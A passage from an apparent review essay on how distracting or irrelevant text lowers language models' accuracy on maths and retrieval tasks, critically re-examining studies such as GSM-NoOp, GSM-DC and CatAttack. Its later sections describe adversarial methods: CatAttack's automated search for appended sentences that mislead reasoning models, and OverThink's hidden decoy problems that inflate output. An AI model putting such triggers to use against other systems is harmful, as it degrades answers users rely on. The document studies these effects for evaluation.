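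GSM-Symbolic tested worked examples in two ways. In the first, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause, which should have made the right steps obvious. Scores mostly stayed within their usual variation, though some weaker models improved a lot. In the second, the prompt contained eight different GSM-NoOp problems with solutions that ignored the clause. Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This counts against the idea that the models used the clause only because they guessed the questioner wanted them to, since the examples showed that it should be ignored. But both models are small, and in the GSM-IC experiments a single worked example with a distractor did help.

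Even if all four steps hold, they don't fully support the conclusion. Schoolchildren also lose accuracy when a problem contains a number they don't need, and some of them calculate with it because most school problems require every number. That is a form of pattern matching, but it doesn't show that those children can't reason about the rest of the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that the results of a pupil who really understood the mathematics wouldn't vary as much as the models' do when names change, but they didn't test any pupils.

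### Whether the clauses are irrelevant

Critics have concentrated on the first step. When someone says that Oliver picked 88 kiwis but five were small, the "but" suggests that the five are some kind of exception. A reader who expects speakers to mention only what matters may conclude that the small ones don't count.

Two other published examples have the unneeded information in the question itself. In one, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is plainly wrong because the question asks what he should pay now. The other asks how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and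 got $39. If the question is taken literally, $60 is right, because donating the food afterwards doesn't change what it cost. But an "if" in a maths question normally introduces something the solver should use, so some good pupils would probably answer $39 too.

A March 2026 re-test, published as a forum post, was meant to measure how much of the drop comes from clauses like these. Apple, where most of the GSM-Symbolic researchers worked, had not released GSM-NoOp, so the re-test used the public GSM-Symbolic problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new clause for each of 1,000 of them. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then labelled each of the 945 usable clauses as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labelled only 117 of them (12.4%) as truly irrelevant.

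One clause that passed was "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off", in a problem about a later total. One that failed was "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which makes the problem ambiguous because it gives a second price for the same item. Some failures were worse, such as a clause saying that a review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which plausibly changes his score.

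GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the problems in the re-test, with the original study's prompt format. On the full, unaudited set, the drop closely matched the one from 2024. On the 117 audited problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, not distinguishable from zero. According to the post, the models had reasonably judged that the extra information might matter. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the 2024 study also tested that model, so its drop can't have disappeared because the model was newer.

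### Objections to the re-test

The re-test has not been formally peer reviewed, although its code and data are public. Its main weakness is that nobody outside Apple can check whether the original clauses were as ambiguous as the new ones. A similar drop in accuracy on the unaudited set suggests that they were, but two sets of clauses can lower accuracy by the same amount for different reasons.

The small size of the audited set also limits the result. If the clause turns three of the 117 answers from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, the drop is 1.7 points, with a 95% interval of about −1.6 to 5.0 by the paired formula. That range includes the 3.8 points that Hickendorff's Dutch pupils lost on one-step problems. The audit can therefore rule out anything like the old 32-point drop on these clauses, but not a drop as large as the pupils'.

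The re-test also used Claude Opus as a second auditor, which kept about 36% of the clauses. Agreement between the two auditors was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If that figure refers to decisions to keep or reject a clause, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.40, because Opus kept three times as many clauses as GPT-5.5. On the same assumption, Opus accepted nearly nine in ten of the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, so the auditors differed mostly in strictness. The drop was indistinguishable from zero under either auditor.

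A harder problem is that the filter may have kept the distractors that are easiest to ignore. GPT-5.5 rejected clauses it judged a reasonable solver might use, and those are presumably the clauses other language models are most likely to use. If so, the remaining clauses would almost certainly cause only a small drop in accuracy. Human judges would avoid some of this circularity, and researchers could screen maths clauses the way Tetlock and Boettger screened their irrelevant facts.

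Ambiguity can't explain the older GSM-IC results either, so the models of 2022 and 2023 really were easy to distract. One GSM-IC problem asks how many more tickets Jeanne needs for some fairground rides, and the added sentence says that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. No reasonable reader would use the 8, yet off-topic sentences lowered code-davinci-002's score by about 14 points with the chain-of-thought prompt. If the model had merely assumed that every sentence mattered, the instruction to ignore irrelevant information should have removed most of the harm, but it removed about a quarter.

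### A second reconstruction

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, also rebuilt GSM-NoOp, and they found large drops. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that left the standard solution unchanged but was plausible enough to distract. Qu and Gomes also wrote two kinds of neutral clause as controls, both matched in length to the distracting one. The first contained the same numbers in a description with no bearing on the calculation, and the second replaced the numbers with words such as "some". Accuracy with a chain of thought, in percent, was as follows:

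| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 85.9 |
| Neutral, no digits | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| Neutral, same numbers | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Distracting | 78.0 | 55.6 |

A third model, Qwen-2.5-14B, lost 15.6 points with the distracting clause and 2.1 with the neutral clause with the same numbers. Extra text alone therefore did almost no harm to any of the three models. Unneeded numbers did some harm, and a clause that made those numbers look useful did much more.

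These results conflict less with the re-test than they seem to. The audit discarded clauses that a solver might reasonably use, whereas Qu and Gomes discarded clauses that were too easy to ignore. They also required that a clause leave the standard solution unchanged, which is a weaker rule than requiring that no sensible reader would use it. The clause about small kiwis would satisfy their rule. The 5.2 points that Llama lost to neutral clauses with numbers in them are the part of the drop that is hardest to explain as a sensible guess.

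The choice of clause and prompt matters a lot. Gemma-2-9B lost 30 points here, where the prompt had no worked examples, and 57 points in the 2024 study, where it had eight. Both tests took their underlying problems from *GSM-Symbolic*.

*BanglaMATH* (2025) describes a smaller test of 60 problems in Bangla for grades 6 to 8, to which researchers added one to four irrelevant facts by hand. Two models each lost about 20% of their accuracy with two facts added. This figure is rough because each problem accounts for 1.7 percentage points of accuracy.

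The three models Qu and Gomes tested all date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Their study therefore supports the earlier finding for models from that period, but doesn't show whether 2026 models would fail on the same clauses. The re-test includes newer models, but its evidence that they ignore an added clause comes from the clauses that passed its audit.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

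Qu and Gomes also examined the models' internal processing to find out when the mistake happens. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (80 in Llama-3.3-70B), and at each layer it holds a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. They took 346 pairs of problems in which the model answered the version with a neutral clause correctly and the version with a distracting clause wrongly. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations for the distracting version with those from the neutral version, then let the model continue.

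Up to layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36 it had almost no effect (0.10 on a scale where 1 is full restoration), so by then the model had already extracted what it would use from the question. In separate experiments with correctly solved problems, changing the operations needed stopped affecting the answer in the same range of layers, while changing only the numbers affected it until layer 40. Qu and Gomes conclude that the distractor corrupts the choice of operations, after the model has stripped away the story and before it fills in the numbers.

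They then adjusted the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They identified 134 heads in these layers that made the model less likely to start the sentence where it first used the distractor's number. Doubling the output of those heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers. Doubling the output of a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere corrected 19%, so almost any disturbance would have produced a good part of the gain. Doubling the output of the heads that made that sentence more likely corrected 33%, which makes it hard to divide the heads neatly into those that cause the error and those that prevent it.

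This shows where the mistake occurs but not whether it is reasonable. A model could choose the wrong operation because it had matched "smaller" to subtraction or because it had taken the clause as a hint to leave out the small kiwis. The inattentive children in Marzocchi and colleagues' first study also made mistakes in choosing what to calculate.

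## How much distracting text there is and how closely it resembles the problem

A test that adds one clause can't show whether more clauses would do more harm, so several newer experiments vary the added text in measured steps. In most of them, text that could pass for part of the problem does more harm than text that is easy to tell apart from it, which does little until there is a great deal of it. Most of the models tested are small or are not reasoning models, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

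### Problems built from a graph

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems by computer so that they could control the number of irrelevant facts. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, represents each problem as a graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second quantity depends on the first. One small graph has five quantities:

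- A, the T&T supermarkets on the Arts Campus, is 3.
- B, the Zion Markets in the Science Park, is A + 1.
- C, the meat markets on the Arts Campus, is 4 × B.
- D, the seafood supermarkets on the Arts Campus, is A + B + C.
- E, the T&T supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, is 4.

The question asks for C, so the solver needs only A, then B, then C. D and E are distractors. Arrows run from A, B and C into D, but none runs from D or E to A, B or C, so neither distractor can change the answer. A program then turns each quantity into a sentence and shuffles the sentences. The same two-step question can come with one irrelevant sentence or more than a dozen.

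This method avoids the dispute over the small kiwis because the graph determines which facts matter. It also makes the problems unlike school ones. GSM-DC keeps numbers small by replacing each result with its remainder after division by 5 (arithmetic modulo 5), so the correct value of C is 1 instead of 16.

Each solution gets three pass-or-fail scores. *Path accuracy* requires the solver to use every quantity it needs and no others. *Step accuracy* also requires all the arithmetic to be right. *Answer accuracy* depends only on the final number. A solver that calculates D, which isn't needed, and then gives the right value of C passes on answer accuracy but fails on path and step accuracy, so those two scores are stricter tests than the ones in GSM-IC or GSM-NoOp.

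### More distractors and longer solutions

Yang and colleagues tested six chat models on problems with 1 to 15 distractors and solutions of two to five steps, using 100 problems for each combination. Scores fell as distractors increased. On five-step problems, going from one distractor to fifteen lowered Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. The margin of error on these 24-point drops is about 12 points for Grok and 9 for GPT-4.1.

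Answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high, so many solutions that failed on step accuracy must have ended with the right number. Some were probably right by chance, since arithmetic modulo 5 has only five possible answers.

Yang and colleagues report that the error rate grows roughly in proportion to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors and δ is larger for longer solutions. For Grok, they give δ as about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems, so doubling the distractors would raise errors by about 8% on two-step problems and 40% on five-step problems. But the larger exponent doesn't fit Grok's step scores. Its errors on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would put the error rate above 200%. The reported exponent may describe a measure other than the step scores.

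It is still plausible that distractors harm longer solutions more, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If distractors cause a mistake at 5% of steps, a two-step solution will be free of these mistakes 90% of the time and a five-step solution 77% of the time.

### Training on problems with distractors

Yang and colleagues also trained a very small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps, and varied how many distractors the training problems contained. Its step accuracy on new problems of the same lengths, in percent, was as follows:

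| Distractors in training | Clean test | Test with distractors | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 46.0 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 2.5 |
| Medium number | 69.4 | 65.8 | 3.6 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 4.4 |
| Mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 4.9 |

Any training with distractors removed most of the drop. Training with few distractors gave the smallest drop, but it also lowered the score on clean problems by 15 points. Training with many gave the best score on both tests, and Yang and colleagues conclude that difficult distractors matter more than varied ones. It is odd that few distractors lowered the clean score when many did not, and repeated training runs would show whether that pattern is reliable.

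The two stricter scores also distinguish wrong paths from arithmetic errors. When trained without distractors, the model chose the right path on 41.3% of the distracting problems and got every step right on 35.9%. More than nine in ten failures therefore involved a wrong path, which fits Qu and Gomes's finding that a distracting clause disrupts the choice of operations. Distractors may also affect arithmetic, since about 13% of the solutions with a correct path contained an arithmetic error, compared with 2% for a model trained on distracting problems.

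The training helped much less on problems of 16 to 22 steps, which were longer than any in the training set. Even the model trained with many distractors solved only 18.6% of these when they contained distractors. The score rose to 24.2% when the model generated several possible next steps, and a process reward model trained to recognise irrelevant steps and wrong arithmetic chose among them.

*Cutting Through the Noise* (Anantheswaran, 2025) reports a smaller benefit. Training Qwen-2 and Mistral models on word problems with irrelevant numbers improved their performance on such problems by about 8%. GSM-DC may make the task easier to learn because its training and test problems all come from the same sentence templates.

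### Adding text that is easy to tell apart

Unrelated material does little harm when nothing in it could be confused with the problem. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models (ones anyone can download), nine of them reasoning models. They gave each model a chain of four "if X then Y" rules, mixed with 1 to 128 other rules about items with different nonsense names, and asked whether the last item in the chain followed from the first. Only some of the models got worse, and only when there were many extra rules.

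This may understate the harm, since each model saw only 20 prompts for each number of extra rules. For the smaller models, the researchers also stopped adding rules once accuracy fell below 95%, which takes two mistakes, so the results for the longest prompts exclude small models that had already begun to fail. A later phase again increases the number of rules from 1 to 128 but adds a contradiction, which changes the correct answer to "Indeterminate", so it tests something other than distraction.

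Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, used whole problems as distractors. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, places one target problem among others and repeats the target question at the end, telling the model to answer only that. It covers three kinds of problem: school maths, chains in which one invented substance turns into another, and analogies that follow a hidden rule for changing a code. The benchmark varies five features of the presentation while keeping the target problem fixed: the number of other problems, their similarity to the target, a second task, the order of the statements, and vague wording. Average accuracy for five open-weight models, in percent, changed with the number of problems as follows:

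| Problems in the prompt | Maths | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3 | 93.3 | 75.5 |
| 5 | 87.4 | 96.2 | 51.4 |
| 10 | 87.8 | 93.8 | 41.9 |
| 20 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 38.3 |
| 50 | 75.3 | 78.6 | not tested |

Adding 19 extra maths problems lowered the models' average score by only 2.5 points, but adding 49 lowered it by 14. The models differed widely. With 49 extra problems, Qwen3-14B lost 1.5 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 30.5.

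### Distractors that suggest a rival answer

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of resemblance by keeping the number of distractor problems fixed and changing their content. In one target problem, the model must work out how many scones Julia has after giving some away, getting some back and losing a few. A dissimilar distractor is about Gavin's catches in a sports game, and a similar one is about Julia's cookies. Replacing dissimilar distractors with similar ones lowered accuracy by 8.1 points in maths and 31.3 points in analogies, but raised it by 4.0 points in the chains.

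Gupta and colleagues attribute this to what the distractor suggests to the model. In maths and analogies, a similar distractor suggests a competing operation or rule. In the chains, the question names the substance, so the model can find the right chain however similar the others are.

For maths, the experiment can't fully establish this explanation. Both the similar and dissimilar problems call for different operations from the target's. They differ from each other in topic and, in the scones example, in the name used. A model might choose the wrong operation, or it might read the wrong problem about Julia.

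The analogies have a more serious problem. A typical one pairs Nevada with "ho" and Las Vegas with "!ho", and the model must work out that the city's code adds an exclamation mark to the state's. If the distracting examples also pair US states with cities but add a different symbol, the subject no longer shows which rule applies, and the published prompt doesn't say which examples belong with the question. The models scored 21.0% with similar distractors, below the 33% expected from choosing one of the three permitted rules at random. They may have been following the rule that most of the examples suggested, which would be a reasonable guess.

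The same difficulty arises when researchers write better distractors for maths problems. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that many existing distractors are too easy to exclude, such as the humidity in a pet shop in a question about cats. They had a language model write clauses about things already in the problem, such as the number of slices in a medium pizza when the character buys only large and small ones. Their rules also forbid words of contrast such as "but", so the usual wording of the kiwi problem would break them.

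One example clause in the instructions adds a $5 service fee to restaurant bills above $26, in a problem where the bill comes to $25. The answer stays the same, but a careful solver has to calculate the bill and compare it with $26 before ruling out the fee. A clause that fits the problem this closely adds a step to the solution, so a lower score no longer measures distraction alone.

### The same text in a different order

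The order of the text can matter more than the amount. In another CogLoadBench test, each maths prompt contained ten problems of five lines each. Accuracy was 89.5% with the lines in their normal order, 76.3% when Gupta and colleagues shuffled the lines within each problem, and 55.1% when they shuffled them across all ten. Each line kept a label showing which problem it belonged to, so a solver could still collect the right ones. Shuffling across problems lowered accuracy by 34.4 points without adding any text, more than twice the drop from 49 extra problems.

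Adding a second task did less harm. Maths accuracy fell by 6.1 points when the model also had to count how often "the" appeared, and by 3.2 points when it had to multiply 34 by 26. Having to remember three words made almost no difference.

Maths scores fell by 7.9 points when vague wording, "the first person mentioned", replaced a character's name. Gupta and colleagues consider the reference unambiguous, but in a prompt with ten problems, a literal reader might take it to mean the first person in the whole prompt.

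The five models have between 4 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the prompts asked for only a brief explanation with each answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about larger models, or about models that can write a long chain of thought and collect the scattered lines as they go. No people took the test, so it doesn't show whether shuffling would hurt their performance as much.

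Gupta and colleagues included two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a separate test with long documents. They scored answers using F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the reference answer. Averaged over those two models and two open ones, F1 fell from 74.4 to 47.5 when the prompt contained 50 contract excerpts instead of one, and from 45.7 to 23.7 with seven scientific papers instead of one. The amount of text clearly mattered in this test, but the averages don't show how far the two stronger models' scores fell.

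### A small share of misleading passages

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*, kept the length of the prompt fixed and varied how much of it was misleading. Each prompt contained a question, one passage with the answer, and many other passages of 100 to 150 tokens. These other passages were repeated filler about green grass and blue sky, random Wikipedia passages, or hard negatives, which a search tool had found for the question. Another language model screened the hard negatives to remove any that contained the answer.

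With 128,000 tokens of text, accuracy on 200 items from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, was as follows, in percent:

| Model | Filler only | Random passages only | Hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 30.5 | 23.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, most of the accuracy loss occurred only when the passages resembled an answer. The other two models lost most of their accuracy when any real text replaced the filler, and passages that resembled an answer (hard negatives) caused a smaller additional loss.

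Gao and colleagues' main finding is that a small share of hard negatives causes most of the harm. When hard negatives replaced the first 10% of the filler, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 87.0% to 72.5%. Replacing the other 90% lowered it to 62.0%. The first 10% caused 58% of the total loss, when it would have caused only 10% if the harm had grown evenly. (Gao and colleagues attribute the 58% figure to Qwen2.5-7B, but that model's scores give 63%.) In 4,000-token prompts, replacing the first 10% did not lower Llama-3.1-8B's score.

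Ten percent of a very long prompt is still a lot of text, though. At about 125 tokens per passage, it is roughly 100 hard negatives, while a whole prompt of 4,000 tokens contains only about 30 passages. The number of hard negatives explains Llama-3.1-8B's results nearly as well as their share does. The losses below are in points, relative to a prompt of the same length with only filler:

| Shorter prompt, all hard negatives | Loss | 128,000-token prompt, part hard negatives | Loss |
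|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens (about 30 passages) | 6.5 | 3% (about 30) | 9.0 |
| 8,000 tokens (about 60) | 8.5 | 5% (about 50) | 11.0 |
| 16,000 tokens (about 130) | 14.5 | 10% (about 100) | 14.5 |
| 32,000 tokens (about 260) | 14.5 | 20% (about 200) | 16.5 |
| 64,000 tokens (about 510) | 16.5 | 40% (about 410) | 21.0 |

Differences of two or three points mean little here, since two runs with only hard negatives at 4,000 tokens scored 82.5% and 85.0%. The match is about as close on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, two of the other three question sets, but poor at the middle lengths on PopQA. On this reading, the first hundred or so of the roughly thousand misleading passages cause most of the drop in accuracy. About ten of them, 1% of the longest prompt, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions by only 1.5 points.

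### Why the harm levels off

Gao and colleagues explain the curve with the way a model's attention heads divide their weight among tokens. A head gives every token a score, and a token's weight is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. If a share *p* of the distracting text is hard negatives, the weight on the passage with the answer is approximately

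1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*)

Here *a* is what the distracting text would add to the sum if it were all filler, *b* is what it would add if it were all hard negatives, and *c* is what the rest of the prompt adds, all measured relative to the passage with the answer. In the heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses to find information, hard negatives scored 5.83 higher than filler on average, so each of their tokens counted about 340 times as much (*e*^5.83). When hard negatives make up 10% of the distracting text, they already take about 97% of the weight that goes to it, so raising their share further changes little.

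The formula explains the shape of the curve better than the size of the drop. It implies that the weight on the right passage also falls by about 97% over the first tenth, yet accuracy falls by only a sixth. The formula is consistent with counting passages, because the term *pb* depends on the number of hard-negative tokens.

Removing some of the misleading passages, called hard negatives, may not help much more than removing random passages. Gao and colleagues ran two tests that started with 131,000 tokens. In the first, 80% were hard negatives, which they gradually removed. In the second, 20% were hard negatives, and they removed random passages instead. Accuracy improved by almost the same amount in both until the prompts were down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard negatives was better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the first prompt and 97% of the second. Accuracy improved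 in the second test even though all the hard negatives remained, so prompt length and ordinary text matter as well as the number of misleading passages.

### Related details in Bangla maths

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 3,685 maths problems in Bangla with distractors tied closely to the story. In the baker's problem from the opening section, their three types might be the number of rolls another baker makes, the weight of each roll, and a plan to give five rolls away that the baker then cancels. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker with mathematical training checked that the answers stayed the same. The results on the two sets of source problems, MGSM and MSVAMP, were as follows, in percent:

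| Model | MGSM, clean | MGSM, distractors | MSVAMP, clean | MSVAMP, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (standard) | 76.8 | 54.3 | 72.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 82.8 | 62.9 | 78.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 88.0 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 66.9 |

Qwen3-8B lost 17.5 and 14.2 points, and the smaller reasoning model lost 19.9 and 15.1. Both kept more of their accuracy than Gemma, but the models differ in more than their reasoning training, so the comparison can't show that this training caused the difference. Quantities belonging to other people or places caused the most errors.

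Al Nazi and colleagues also tried making models sort the facts, using a method called DAGGER. The model writes a graph much like those behind GSM-DC and marks each quantity as needed or as a distractor, and a program then calculates the answer. Before any extra training, using this format instead of ordinary worked steps reduced Gemma 3 12B's drop in accuracy from distractors from about 23 points to about 13 on both sets. Training then raised its accuracy with distractors to 64.0% and 66.8%, but the drops were still 14.4 and 12.0 points. The format therefore accounts for most of the gain in robustness, while training mainly made the model better at the problems in general.

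The trained model used an average of 359 tokens per problem, compared with 3,128 for Qwen3-8B. Al Nazi and colleagues say that reasoning models use about 5.2 times as many tokens as standard ones, which is the ratio of Qwen3-8B's average to Gemma 3 12B's 599. Distractors increased Qwen3-8B's own output by a smaller factor, from 2,074 to 3,662 tokens on MGSM (1.8 times) and from 1,802 to 3,534 on MSVAMP (2.0 times). The model could write at most 7,168 tokens, so some of its errors may have occurred because it reached that limit before giving an answer.

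## An unrelated sentence added to any maths problem

In most of the experiments so far, a small amount of text that was easy to tell apart from the problem did little harm. The best-known claim to the contrary comes from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), a study of sentences unrelated to the problem. It reports that adding a fact about cats to any maths problem more than doubles a model's chance of getting it wrong. Based on the paper's own figures, the effect seems much smaller, and the cat fact may have none.

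### Searching for sentences that work

Rajeev and colleagues looked for short pieces of text that would mislead a reasoning model on any problem. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so their procedure, CatAttack, searched with a cheaper chat model, DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o generated text to add before or after a problem, V3 answered the modified problem, and a third model judged the answer. If V3 was right, GPT-4o received the failed attempt and generated new text, up to 20 times.

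They started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong with nothing added. For 574 of the remaining 1,618 (35%), the search found a version that V3 got wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also failed on 114 of those 574. When the researchers checked R1's failures by hand, only about 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and R1's answer was really wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures. From these they picked three sentences that could follow any problem:

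- **Advice:** "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- **Trivia:** "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- **Hint:** "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

The 35% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because V3 could get many problems wrong by chance in 20 attempts. If it erred on just over 2% of attempts, whatever the added text, it would still give at least one wrong answer on more than a third of the problems. A search like this can only supply candidates that still need to be tested on new problems.

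### What "300%" measures

For that test, Rajeev and colleagues drew 225 problems from nine sources, from school exercises to olympiads. They tested R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. They divided the error rate with the added sentence by the error rate without it. R1 got 1.5% of the plain problems wrong, and the distilled model got about 2.8% wrong, judging by the published figures. The table uses these base rates to convert each ratio into extra wrong answers per 100 problems.

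| Added sentence | R1, ratio | R1, extra errors per 100 | Distilled model, ratio | Distilled model, extra errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.94 | 2.7 |
| Trivia | 1.0 | 0 | 1.24 | 0.7 |
| Hint | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.24 | 0.7 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

The headline figure comes from the last row, where R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or three more wrong answers per hundred. Rajeev and colleagues call this a "greater than 300% increase" in their abstract, but a threefold rate is an increase of 200%. An increase of more than 300% would have put R1's error rate above 6%. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* repeated the 300% figure, though it also printed both error rates, so readers can work out the real difference. R1 kept 97% of its accuracy even on this combined count.

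The table supports the claim about cats even less. It numbers the sentences instead of naming them, and the rows above are labelled on the assumption that the numbers follow the order of the paper's list of example sentences. If that order is right, the cat fact didn't change R1's error rate. If it isn't, the claim still fails for these two models, because no single sentence more than doubled either model's errors.

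Rajeev and colleagues also call the hint the most effective sentence for every model, which is true of R1 but not of the distilled model, where the advice did more harm.

### Three chances to fail

The combined row counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. The model therefore has three chances to go wrong, while the 1.5% baseline is the error rate for one attempt at each unaltered problem. If R1 attempted each unaltered problem three times and its errors were independent, it would get at least one wrong answer on 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of the problems, almost the same as the published 4.5%. Under the same assumption, the distilled model would fail on 8.2%, slightly more than the 8.0% it failed on with the three sentences.

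In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so three plain runs would give lower figures than these. The fairest comparison available is the average of the three single-sentence ratios, which is about 1.6 for R1 and 1.5 for the distilled model. That is roughly one extra wrong answer per hundred problems. R1's baseline error rate of 1.5% is three or four of the 225 problems, so a handful that it gets right on some runs and wrong on others could account for much of the difference.

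The numbers behind the breakdown by source are even smaller. Rajeev and colleagues' percentages for the nine sources add up to 8.0%, the distilled model's combined total, so they seem to be shares of the whole test. If so, 0.5% is about one problem, and the finding that one set of school problems was more vulnerable than the olympiad problems is based on four or five failures in the school set and two in the olympiad set. The Decoder mentions error rates up to ten times higher for R1, apparently on a single source, but each source supplied only about 25 problems.

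### Why the three sentences differ

The published examples suggest that the sentences mislead models in different ways. In one, Kim spends $25,000 to open a shop, has expenses of $1,500 a month, and takes 10 months to recover the cost. She needs $2,500 a month after expenses, so her revenue is $4,000. With the savings advice added, V3 answered $4,625, which would be correct if Kim saved a fifth of her profit, because she would then have to make $3,125 a month to have $2,500 left. V3 seems to have treated the advice as a condition of the problem. In a problem about money, unlike one about geometry, the advice is an on-topic distractor with a usable number, much like the clause about small kiwis.

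The hint also differs from an unrelated sentence, because it concerns the answer itself and could be useful if the person asking knew something. In a triangle problem whose answer is 61, R1 made a mistake in one equation and found that no length would fit. It then wrote that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175" and gave 175. The mistake in the equation was an ordinary one, but the hint determined which answer R1 gave once it was stuck. A student in an exam might well do the same. The hint therefore tests how far a model trusts a suggestion, which is closer to testing it with corrupted content than with unrelated text.

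Another example of the hint is hard to interpret. Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's, so Bob weighs 160 pounds. The model's answer is shown changing from 171.43 to 160, as if the hint had corrected it. The two answers are probably printed in the wrong order, since 171.43 is closer to the hint's 175.

Only the cat fact is unrelated to almost every problem. Its example asks for the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips when the first two are heads. The correct answer is 7/128, but V3 gave 7/32 with the cat fact added. Nothing about sleeping cats leads to 7/32, so V3 could easily make the same mistake on some runs without the cat fact.

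### The missing control

Rajeev and colleagues reran the unaltered problems several times to estimate the baseline, but they had no control condition using sentences that the search didn't select. Collinear AI, where half of the researchers worked, describes the same design on its *CatAttack* code page. The user picks the best sentences by hand and compares each with the baseline over six runs.

The three sentences were selected from thousands of attempts, so the average unrelated sentence probably does less harm. Searching for a harmful sentence and confirming that it works on new problems is enough to show that an attacker could find one. But to show that reasoning models are bad at ignoring unrelated remarks, researchers would need to draw sentences at random, such as the one about the library's closing time.

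The cat fact provides some indirect evidence. It passed the selection and is the most like a random remark, yet it had no measurable effect on R1. Qu and Gomes's neutral clauses without digits also did almost no harm.

The closest test to unselected noise is *ArithmAttack*, in which Abedin, Qamar and colleagues added extra punctuation marks to problems from GSM8K and a second set of arithmetic problems. All eight of their models showed some vulnerability. But stray punctuation makes the problem itself harder to read, so it is more like blur in an image than an unrelated sentence at the end. Other maths tests in the survey by Wang and colleagues are even less like unselected noise. One changes a problem so that its original solution no longer works, and another swaps operator symbols or removes data that the solver needs.

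### Longer answers

The added sentences may have had a larger effect on length than on accuracy. Rajeev and colleagues counted how often an answer with an added sentence was much longer than the answer to the plain problem. The figures are percentages of answers:

| Model | More than 1.5 times as long | More than twice as long | More than 4 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 26.4 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
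| o3-mini | 16.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| R1 | 28.0 | 16.2 | 4.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2 | 32.5 | 15.3 |

The paper concludes that the method doubles the response's length at least 16% of the time. This is true of the two DeepSeek models but not of either OpenAI model, o1 or o3-mini. In the triangle problem, R1's output grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420, though R1 spent some of the extra tokens checking a suggestion that a careful solver might also check.

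There is no second run without the added sentence to compare with, and a model's answers to the same question vary in length. Suppose R1's answers fell within a factor of about 1.6 of their typical length two thirds of the time, and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A second plain run would then be more than 1.5 times as long as the first in 28% of cases and more than twice as long in 16%, so random variation alone would match R1's results. It would be more than four times as long in only 2% of cases, so random variation is a weaker explanation for the very long answers. If R1 varies less than this, as it may, the added sentences do have an effect. A second plain run would show whether they do, as would a count of answers that became *shorter* by the same factors.

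Attackers can lengthen answers much more by adding content the model has to work through. Rajeev and colleagues cite OverThink, an attack that hides decoy problems in documents the model has to read and increases its output by up to 46 times.

### The untested claim about people

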